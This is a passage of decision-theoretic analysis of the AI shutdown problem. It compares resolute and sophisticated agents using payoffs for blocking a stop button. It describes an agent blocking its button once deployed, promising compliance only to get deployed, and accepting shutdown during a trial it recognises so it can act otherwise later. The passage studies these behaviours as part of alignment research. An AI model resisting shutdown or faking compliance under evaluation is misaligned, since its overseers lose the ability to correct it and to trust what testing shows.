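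A resolute agent keeps to the plan it chose at the outset. If that plan includes stopping when told to, the agent will stop even if by then it would prefer to continue. If the agent never expected a review, its resoluteness may make it harder for the reviewer to correct, because it will keep to a plan that doesn't allow for one. Resoluteness also doesn't help if the best plan at the outset is to block the stop button.

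The agent's best plan can change if the developer decides whether to run it at all. Suppose she will run it only if she expects it to leave its button alone, and that not being run is worth 0 to the agent. Using the earlier figures, running is worth 70 if the agent leaves the button alone and 94 if it blocks the button. A sophisticated agent will block the button once it is running. If the developer foresees this, she won't run it and it gets 0, so it would prefer a button that it couldn't block. A resolute agent plans to leave the button alone and keeps to the plan, so a developer who foresees this will run it, and it gets 70.

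The developer has to tell these agents apart, but both would promise to leave the button alone if a promise got them deployed. A trial run may not distinguish them either, because a sophisticated agent that recognises the trial will accept shutdown during it to be deployed later.
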